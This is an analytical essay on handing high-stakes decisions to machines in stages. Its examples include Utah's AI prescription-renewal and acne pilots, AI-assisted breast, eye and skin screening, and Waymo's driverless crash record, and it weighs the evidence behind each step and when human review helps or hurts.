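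Afroogh and colleagues would choose the machine's role by the risk and complexity of the task. The machine would act alone on simple, low-risk tasks and work alongside people on harder ones. On tasks that are both complex and high-risk, a person would lead and the machine would criticise the person's decision. Using the machine as a critic makes sense, because people who have already reached their own view are less likely to anchor on the machine's. But Afroogh and colleagues give too little weight to who is better at the task, which made the largest difference in the meta-analysis they cite. Their scheme calls for human oversight of simple, high-risk tasks even if the overseer would make the result worse.

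Whatever the design, the organisation has to measure how well the human and the model perform together, as well as how well the model performs alone. A new version may score higher on tests because it has become better at things its users already know, and then their decisions will hardly improve. A hospital can keep measuring how well doctors perform unaided by withholding the advice in a small random share of cases, which also gives them regular practice without it. Withholding the advice is acceptable only while the hospital is unsure whether it helps.

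### Short, skipped or permanent

The advisory stage should be short when the machine alone does better than a person advised by it and makes fewer of the most harmful errors. The organisation still needs some time in this stage to hear experts' objections and learn which cases the machine handles badly. It can then let the machine decide the cases where the machine has proved better and give the rest to people. Keeping a person in charge of every decision would lower accuracy, and that person's own skills may be fading.

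Skipping the advisory stage makes sense when people could not use the advice properly. If an agent takes thousands of small, reversible actions a day, asking somebody to approve each one will teach its owner less than silent running followed by a trial in which the agent acts alone within tight limits and staff check the results. A weak model that mostly repeats what its users know should stay in silent running until it improves, because its advice could make their decisions worse.

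A machine can remain an adviser permanently where people have information it cannot get and the pair does better than either alone, or where the machine has no realistic prospect of working by itself. Penda's tool costs about four cents a patient, improves the notes and has raised no safety concern, and somebody has to examine the patient anyway. The Colorado child-protection score is a similar case with better evidence of benefit, and it helped workers notice risks that it did not include.

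Some tools should not move to a later stage. Interim figures from Dane County show that the judge decided as well without the risk score as with it, and that following the score alone would have led to worse decisions. Accuracy therefore gives the county no reason to expand the score's role, and there is little reason to keep showing it to the judge.

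## Medical systems that have moved through the stages

Most of the staged schemes described so far are proposals or small demonstrations, but regulators and hospitals have already moved several medical systems part of the way towards deciding alone. Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions. Swedish and German screening programmes use AI to help read breast X-rays, American clinics use it to check the eyes of people with diabetes, and hospitals in England use it to sort people with suspicious moles. The evidence for these steps ranges from a very large randomised trial to a count of how often a company's own doctors agreed with its software.

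### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can suspend a state rule for a company that wants to test an AI product, if the agency in charge of the rule agrees. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot would renew prescriptions. The service opened in January 2026 and charges patients $4 per renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore.

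The harm from a wrong renewal depends on the drug. Another month of unneeded allergy tablets does very little harm, but a patient who stays on a blood thinner after starting a medicine that interacts with it could have a fatal bleed. Failing to renew a prescription can also do harm. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder attributes about 30% of that problem to obstacles in getting a prescription, so easier renewals could address only part of it.

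The agreement limits the stakes mainly by restricting which drugs it covers. It includes about 190 common medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, since the list includes metformin, for which the memorandum says kidney tests are relevant, and chlorthalidone, for which it proposes requiring a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

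The software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot start a drug or change a dose. Patients first prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or its label, and the software checks a national database for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, allergies, symptoms, other medicines and whether the drug still works. If it finds no problem, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

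The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after it takes effect |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

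Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, a secondary account, instead describes a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases. That would be a much weaker safeguard than the full review in the agreement, because doctors would never see most of the software's early mistakes.

The agreement lists what the company must measure in phase 1: the share of requests the software approves, how often doctors agree with the software and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy. It does not set a pass mark for any of them. The approval rate is an odd benchmark for safety, since software that approved every request would get the highest score.

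Utah gave another company, Legion, a clearer standard to meet before advancing. Legion's software renews psychiatric prescriptions, and doctors must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to a comparison of the two pilots by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second.

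Doctronic had little evidence about prescription renewals before it began. Its proposal relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its software and human clinicians reached the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Diagnosing a new patient is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe.

### The first five months

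Utah published Doctronic's first results in May 2026. The software recommended renewal for 72% of requests and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals at first review. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

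The 91% is the better guide to how the software compares with one doctor, because getting a second opinion only on the cases the first doctor queried can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If each doctor queried 9% of renewals and two doctors' doubts were unrelated, at least one would approve 99% of the renewals, but both would approve only 83%. Real doctors' doubts overlap, so the gap would be smaller, but a gate that required approval from either doctor would still be easier to pass than one that required approval from both.

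Neither figure would have met Legion's standard of more than 98%. The same figures could pass under a lower standard, and the published agreement does not state the pass mark. Falling short of Legion's standard would not mean that Doctronic's software is unsafe, since a request for a laboratory result does not prove that the renewal was wrong.

Doctronic's own doctors supplied the reviews, and the sample was small. The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might not know about it either, and the two would agree because they lacked the same information. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. That is reassuring about the software's decisions but does not show what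 both were missing. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The software was also cautious. Doctors considered 31% of its escalations unnecessary, and these made up about nine of every 100 requests. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office welcomed this caution and wrote that it was not "rushing" to reduce it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. If it does so before phase 2, the version that starts working without prior approval will be less cautious than the one doctors reviewed.

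The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's earlier status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covered roughly the pilot's first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where its software and doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as no higher than "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the pilot's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

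The office also wrote that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. Patients will therefore start receiving renewals that no doctor has approved before anyone knows whether the service improves their health. Utah could have started collecting outcomes in phase 1, when the risk was lowest, although 250 patients would have been too few to settle the question.

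### The medical board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its letter carried the names of 11 of its 14 members, who wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that a doctor should use each renewal to adjust doses, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

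State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). They said that medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop phase 1, but the board was mainly concerned about renewals without a doctor, which the plan allows from phase 2. The office has since set up a working group with the board.

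The office gave a fuller answer in a May memorandum. It said the realistic alternative is often a busy doctor approving renewals from a queue with little individual review, rather than a careful reassessment. It added that Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. But the office acknowledged that these comparisons were imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and a full medical history matters most in long-term illness.

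The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a video appointment. It decided only to recommend that the company encourage patients to accept one of these, because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. It proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, for example, the software would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and pass the case to a doctor if the patient answered yes to any question. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days. These rules match the software's role to the risk of each drug, which the original agreement did only by excluding some drugs.

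Responsibility for mistakes caused another dispute. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped most claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* now explains that a licensed doctor's name is on every prescription and that patients keep their right to sue. But under the agreement, the state will not discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct solely for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the software handled, so the doctor's name provides less accountability than it seems to.

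National organisations mostly sided with the board. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, supported suspension and wanted oversight that was "substantive, not symbolic". The head of the American Medical Association had told Fortune (2026) at the launch that clinical decisions without appropriate oversight put patients at risk.

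Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, was more sympathetic. She argued in a commentary, summarised in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, that Utah's shortage of doctors made the idea worth considering. But an expiring prescription also brings people to a doctor, who may notice other health problems. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also criticises the state for having no plans for an independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings, though Utah has since acted on both.

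Lawyers question whether the state had the power to approve the system by itself. States license doctors, but the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Dinsmore also raises the concern that software which makes clinical judgements may be practising medicine without a licence.

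### A gate for each group of drugs

The office later changed the requirements for moving from phase 1 to phase 2. Each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions separately and receive the office's approval. The office also removed two drugs from the list, flecainide (for irregular heartbeats) and butalbital (for headaches).

Counting by group is a clear improvement. If 2% of renewals are for blood thinners, doctors might have reviewed only five of those under the old rule before the software began renewing them alone. The new rule requires them to review 250. That is still too few to rule out a serious error rate of about 1%, but doctors will at least have examined the software's work on the drugs that can do the most harm.

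In July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase 1. A doctor was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, despite many headlines about AI prescribing on its own. The agreement's first term ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it or allowed any group of drugs into phase 2.

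### From renewals to first prescriptions

In September 2026 Utah went further by letting software diagnose a condition and choose the first treatment. Nolla Health's app assesses acne in adults from photographs of the face and answers to set questions. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it chooses from plans that doctors approved in advance. The app excludes patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

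Nolla gives the machine a larger task than Doctronic does, but the stakes are lower. Doctronic relies on a doctor's earlier diagnosis and choice of drug, while Nolla makes both decisions itself. A wrong acne cream will usually cause only irritation or wasted time, whereas a wrong heart medicine can kill. The main danger with Nolla is an exceptional case, such as a pregnant patient whom the software fails to exclude.

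ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a three-stage pilot in which software prescribes acne treatment. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions every day. After that, doctors review a sample each week. Daily review suits acne treatment because a patient given the wrong cream can stop using it the next day, before it has done much damage.

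The state's own description is stricter in some respects. It requires two independent doctors to approve each early prescription. To leave this stage, the software must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time and must not miss any "hard stop", meaning a case that it should have refused or passed on. The hard-stop condition matters more than the agreement rate, because a disagreement over two mild creams lowers that rate as much as a prescription that could harm a pregnancy. But 100 patients may include very few hard stops, so the state should also test the software on invented hard-stop cases.

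Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations before the pilot. Like Doctronic's figures, this one measures agreement and comes from the company. A state can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot also raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's approval.

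If a severe adverse event occurs, the state requires the company to report it within 24 hours and return to full prior review, which is a rollback rule with a clear trigger. Nolla's pilot runs until October 2027. Utah has also approved a third company's renewal service and an app that designs pelvic-floor exercises, but neither had started by early October 2026. In its slides for the medical board, the state mentions about 40 more proposals.

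### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening has much stronger evidence. In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray), although more than 99% of the women have no cancer. A missed cancer may grow for two years before the next appointment, while a false alarm leads to anxiety and more tests, sometimes including a biopsy.

The Swedish MASAI trial used software to determine how many radiologists read each mammogram. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. A radiologist still saw every image and decided whether to call the woman back.

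Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) carried out a planned safety check on the first 80,000 women. They had decided beforehand that AI-supported screening had to detect more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It detected 6.1, against 5.1 with standard double reading, so the trial could continue. The final results below come from Hernström and colleagues (2025) and Gommers and colleagues (2026).

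| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Interval cancers are those that appear between a clear screening result and the next screening. A fall in interval cancers is better evidence that screening is catching dangerous cancers than a rise in the number found at screening, because some of those grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Treating these slow-growing cancers does more damage than leaving them alone.

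The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set out to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher, and the trial showed this, but not that the AI reduces interval cancers. The AI cut the number of readings by 44%, so the programme saved radiologists a lot of time without a large loss of safety.

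The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is easy to overrate. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been found within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and finding these early could save lives, but others might never have caused harm. Researchers will need results from later screening rounds, and eventually data on deaths, to tell how many there are of each kind.

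### Breast screening in Germany, and reading without a radiologist

The German PRAIM study followed a working screening programme instead of assigning women at random. It covered 463,094 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists still read each mammogram. The software labelled more than half of the images as normal and showed a warning when a radiologist was about to clear an image it had rated highly suspicious.

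Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and called back slightly fewer women. The software's warnings, which appear only after the radiologist has formed a view, led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Its "normal" labels appear beforehand and could make radiologists less careful in their examination.

The study is weaker than MASAI in two ways. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, so the two groups of women may have differed. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could measure, but some may remain. They also did not report interval cancers in this first analysis, so readers cannot tell how many cancers radiologists missed when they used the software.

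Letting the software clear images alone would be a much larger step. Raya-Povedano and colleagues (2021) tested this idea on past examinations in Córdoba, Spain, and estimated that it could reduce the reading workload by about 70% without finding fewer cancers. A later trial in the same city, AITIC, was designed so that no radiologist would read the images the software considered low-risk. The MASAI results can't justify this step, because a radiologist in that trial could still catch a cancer in an image with a low score. Before removing that radiologist, a programme would need to know how many cancers the single readers found in low-scoring images and how serious those cancers were.

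### An eye test without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, but many people with diabetes miss them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised a system called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, that could screen for this damage in an ordinary doctor's surgery. It was the first medical AI the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

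A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year. If the photographs are not good enough, it gives no result. The software alone determines the screening result, but a specialist examines anyone it refers before treatment begins. Its mistakes therefore pose the greatest risk to patients it wrongly clears.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had never done this work before and received a few hours of training, so the trial measured how the system would perform in its intended setting. A specialist reading centre judged the same patients' eyes using wider photographs and a retinal scan, neither of which the software had.

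The system's sensitivity was 87.2%, above the trial's target of 85%, and its specificity was 90.7%, above the target of 82.5%. But its true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 81.8%, which is below the target. At the measured sensitivity, it missed about one in eight people who should have seen a specialist. It produced a result for 96.1% of patients.

That miss rate is tolerable mainly because the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should return in a year. If each test missed one in eight cases at random, two tests in a row would miss about one in 60. The actual figure is probably higher, because whatever made the software miss the disease the first time may still be there the second time. Annual testing also doesn't protect a patient who doesn't come back.

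The right comparator is also sometimes a referral, which patients may not follow up, rather than a specialist's examination. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to the AI test at their usual clinic or to a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone offered the AI test completed it, but only 22% of the others had an eye examination within six months. A fairly accurate test that patients take can find more disease than a better one that most of them miss. The trial did not measure whether the AI test helped preserve patients' sight, which would take a much larger group and many years.

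Adoption was slow after authorisation. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) counted only about 15,000 US insurance claims for AI eye tests of this kind up to mid-2023, although more than 35 million Americans have diabetes. Even when a regulator allows a system to work alone, clinics still have to buy the camera, train staff and get paid for the test.

### Discharging people with skin lesions in England

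A mistake by DERM, the skin cancer system described earlier, can be more dangerous than a mistake by the eye test. Some skin cancers spread quickly, and a patient discharged by mistake may have no later appointment at which someone could notice the error. Hospitals first had a dermatologist or another professional check the cases that DERM proposed to discharge. Some have since removed that check for certain patients. Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, for instance, has let the system discharge people with harmless-looking lesions without a consultant seeing them.

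In 2025 the system received European certification as a device in the highest risk class, which allows it to work without human review. In May that year NICE recommended it for use on condition that hospitals collect more evidence over three years. NICE accepted some uncertainty in return for shorter waits. There is little evidence of how accurate the system is for people with black or brown skin, which is one of the most important gaps for hospitals to fill.

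On the figures given earlier, if 60 of 1,000 urgent referrals have cancer, DERM alone might discharge about 689 people, three of whom (one in 230) have cancer. A human check might find two of those three. The reviewer would have to examine about 345 proposed discharges for each cancer found, which would take about 11.5 hours at two minutes a case.

Whether that is a good use of a dermatologist's time depends on what else the dermatologist would do. If there is a long queue of patients who probably have cancer, the same hours might prevent more harm there. If the hospital just saves the money, patients bear a small extra risk and get nothing in return. The type of cancer matters too. Most of the cancers reviewers found among the proposed discharges at the hospital in north-west England were of a kind that rarely spreads, but missing one melanoma could do more harm than missing many of those.

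To learn the system's true miss rate, hospitals would also have to check the national cancer registry for several years after each discharge, because some cancers grow slowly.

### What opened each gate

| System | Machine's role | Main evidence for that role |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, Utah | Proposes renewals that a doctor must approve (phase 1) | A company study of a different task |
| Nolla, Utah | Proposes acne treatments that a doctor must approve (stage 1) | Agreement with clinicians |
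| MASAI, Sweden | Decides whether one or two radiologists read an image | Tests on past images, then a randomised trial that counted missed cancers |
| PRAIM, Germany | Labels images and warns radiologists | Cancers found and women called back, without random assignment |
| IDx-DR, United States | Decides who needs to see an eye specialist | Accuracy against an expert reading centre |
| DERM, England | Discharges some patients from the urgent pathway | Accuracy against biopsies and specialists' diagnoses |

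The best evidence about patients' outcomes comes from MASAI, where a human still read every image. The two systems that decide without a clinician began doing so on evidence of their accuracy. If regulators asked for more proof as the machine's influence increased, one would expect the opposite.

Measuring accuracy instead of outcomes was partly justified for the eye test. Blindness from diabetes takes years to develop, and a trial that waited for it would have delayed a useful product for a long time. The reading centre graded the disease on a scale that earlier long-term studies had linked to later loss of sight. Accuracy against that scale is a reasonable substitute for outcomes, and better than agreement with whichever doctor happened to review the case. Biopsy is an even firmer standard for skin cancer, but it can't be used to check results for patients who were not biopsied.

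Utah's next gates depend mostly on agreement with doctors, the weakest of these kinds of evidence. For Doctronic, the office must also judge how closely the system must match doctors, since the published agreement doesn't set a threshold. Regulators' judgement played a part elsewhere too, since somebody had to decide that 85% was an acceptable target for the eye test and that a 20% rise in interval cancers was the largest acceptable in the Swedish trial. But in both cases the researchers fixed the number before they saw the results, so nobody could lower the standard to fit the system's performance.

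Utah could get better evidence without much difficulty. It could have outside doctors check a random sample of renewals against patients' full medical records, which would reveal problems that the chatbot never asked about. It could also offer the service to a random half of the people who apply, and compare missed doses, emergency visits and hospital admissions in the two groups. This comparison would also test the medical board's objection. A doctor can correctly agree that a patient should have another 90 days of blood pressure tablets, and the patient can still go another year without a blood pressure check.

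## The argument for letting a machine make high-stakes decisions

In American clinics and some English hospitals, software already clears patients without a clinician's review. The general case for letting a machine make high-stakes decisions has five premises:

1. The right comparison is with the best available alternative, not with perfection.
2. The machine does less harm than that alternative in the conditions of use.
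3. Human review of each case adds nothing, or costs more through delay and error than it saves.
4. People will notice the machine's failures and can reverse them.
5. Someone answers for the outcome, and those affected can contest it.

If all five hold, the machine may decide. The first is a judgement about which comparison is fair. Whether the others are true can vary by system and by city. Driverless taxis are a good test of them because a mistake can kill, no person approves each driving decision, and the evidence about the results is unusually detailed.

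### The best available alternative

Somebody or something has to make the decision, so rejecting a machine means accepting the errors of whoever decides instead. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars would have killed 30,000 instead, a regulator who banned them because 30,000 deaths are too many would have accepted more than 7,000 additional deaths.

Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* relays an objection to this reasoning. A company testing a new cancer drug cannot sidestep the rules on trials by pointing out that patients would die of cancer anyway. The objection is a good reason to test driverless cars under supervision, but not to require perfection. Drug regulators accept treatments that harm some patients if the treatments do more good than existing ones, but they insist on evidence from trials that somebody can stop.

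Deciding which human the machine should beat is harder. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that alcohol or drugs play a part in 28% of American road deaths and that a 60-year-old drives about 3.5 times as safely as a 16-year-old. A car that only matched the average driver would be safer than a drunk driver but more dangerous than a careful, sober one. *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (Conversable Economist, 2025) reports the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's point that algorithms make better bail decisions than 90% of judges, but that the best 10% still outperform them, apparently by using information the algorithms lack.

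The best available alternative to an algorithm is whatever the organisation could really provide for the cases in question, including cheaper improvements to the human system. A court cannot give every defendant one of its best judges, so for most defendants the alternative is an ordinary judge, but it could still send the hardest cases to the best judges. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine an automated car that is 10% safer than the average car only because it has automatic emergency braking. Its computer drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle. The automated car saves lives compared with the cars now on the road, but giving the braking system to human drivers would save more.

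### How much better is enough

Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argue that a machine should take over a high-stakes decision only when it is significantly better than a proficient human and so reliable that it hardly matters whether anyone is watching. People stop paying attention to a system that is nearly always right, so these researchers consider a reliable but imperfect machine with a human monitor especially dangerous. Until a machine meets their standard for the whole task, they think an organisation should automate only the parts where it does, or use a plainly fallible tool that keeps people alert.

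The research organisation RAND came close to the opposite conclusion about cars. Its report *The Enemy of Good* compared allowing automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions the researchers explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (RAND, 2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios in detail.

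| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve until they are about 90% safer than human drivers in 2035. That assumption matters far more than the initial 10% advantage. If cars that were 10% safer drove a tenth of all miles, they would prevent about 370 of 37,000 annual deaths. If they were 90% safer and drove 80% of miles, they would prevent about 26,600. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model does not predict how fast the cars will improve or spread. Users supply those figures, along with the growth in travel and any improvement in ordinary cars,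 and the model calculates the resulting deaths.

RAND's researchers considered it implausible that the cars could improve quickly without widespread use. The record of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, makes that less certain. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year, yet they already had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. Waymo needed to drive on real roads to achieve this, so its record supports early use on a small scale much more than it supports selling everybody cars that are barely better than human drivers. A privately owned car would also have to cope with places and weather that Waymo's taxis avoid, so improving it might take longer.

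According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), the report concluded that the 10% standard might be too permissive given what people expect of machines, and that a middle ground might save the most lives. Nidhi Kalra, one of its two authors, feared that a single crash could cause a backlash that halted the whole industry. Her husband had co-founded a driverless vehicle company, though RAND says that neither he nor the company influenced the work.

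A margin of 10% is also very hard to measure. Koopman and Widen point out that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A small mistake about which roads the cars had used could create or erase a 10% advantage. They also cite a 2018 study in which people would tolerate automated cars four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were a hundred times as safe. A company that ignores those answers risks the backlash Kalra feared, though the answers do not show which policy saves the most lives.

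One reason to require a large margin is that a person monitoring a machine may stop paying attention. That reason does not apply to a driverless taxi, which has no person monitoring it. The remaining reason is that a machine may perform worse in use than it did in tests. The margin needed to allow for this depends on how quickly somebody would notice the worse performance.

### Waymo's crash record

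Waymo removed its safety drivers, the trained employees who could take the wheel, over several years. In 2017 it began testing some cars in a suburb of Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, in a limited form, Austin in 2024. In San Francisco, employees took driverless rides before the public could. The cars had to handle different streets in each new city, but their role stayed the same. By early 2026 the service was open to the public in ten American cities, according to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026).

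Crash counts could not have justified the first of these steps. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.24 and 7.2 per million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that proving reliability by test driving would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. Waymo therefore had to rely on other evidence, such as a simulation of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which its software took the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

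There is now much more direct evidence. Waymo publishes the following comparison for driverless miles up to June 2026, in crashes per million miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo takes its crash figures from reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A company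 that owned one of the cars would record one crash in 100 miles, so counting vehicles makes the comparison fair.

Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

The human drivers in this comparison include drunk drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the existing level of danger, and that nobody has reliable figures for how many miles sober people drive. An insurance study answers the objection about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

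Outside researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The second figure relied heavily on judgement, because driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes and the researchers decided that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough to count.

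The reduction in police-reportable crashes also varied by city. It was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo did 4% worse than human drivers. Waymo's own figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. This is compatible with the 35% figure because the two cover different crashes and different years, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the busiest streets, but the gap shows how much the percentage depends on what researchers count.

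Waymo says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. American drivers have about one death per 74 million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would need about 222 million miles without a death to rule out a rate worse than theirs. If one death occurred, it would need about 350 million. The comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in it gets much snow. *Deploying AI* adds that a car is unlikely to meet any particular strange object on the road, but with millions of cars, it is very likely that one of them eventually will.

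Finally, a lower total can hide a new danger to one group. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing. Few people would call that a success. Waymo's figures show no such shift among the groups they cover, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. But these figures would not reveal a problem confined to children leaving school buses, and Koopman lists driving past stopped school buses among the incidents robotaxis have already caused.

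There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars do less harm than human drivers in ordinary city driving, as measured by injuries. The evidence does not yet cover deaths, freeways, snow or other companies' cars. Those companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates.

### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A driverless car has to brake before anyone could approve the decision. A person in the car could at most watch and take over, and IIHS notes that drivers who supervise partly automated cars get bored and trust the system too much.

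In slower decisions a reviewer has time to help, but may still do harm. Suppose a machine errs in 1.5% of cases, and reviewers catch 40% of its errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. For every 100 cases they remove 0.6 errors and add almost 1, so the error rate rises to about 1.9%. To improve the result, they would have to overturn fewer than about 0.6% of the correct decisions. This gets harder as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

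The calculation treats all errors as equal, but review could still be worthwhile if it caught missed cancers while adding some unnecessary appointments. Any harm from the delay it causes counts against review. The experiments on people given advice make it plausible that review can be useless, but don't prove it for any particular job.

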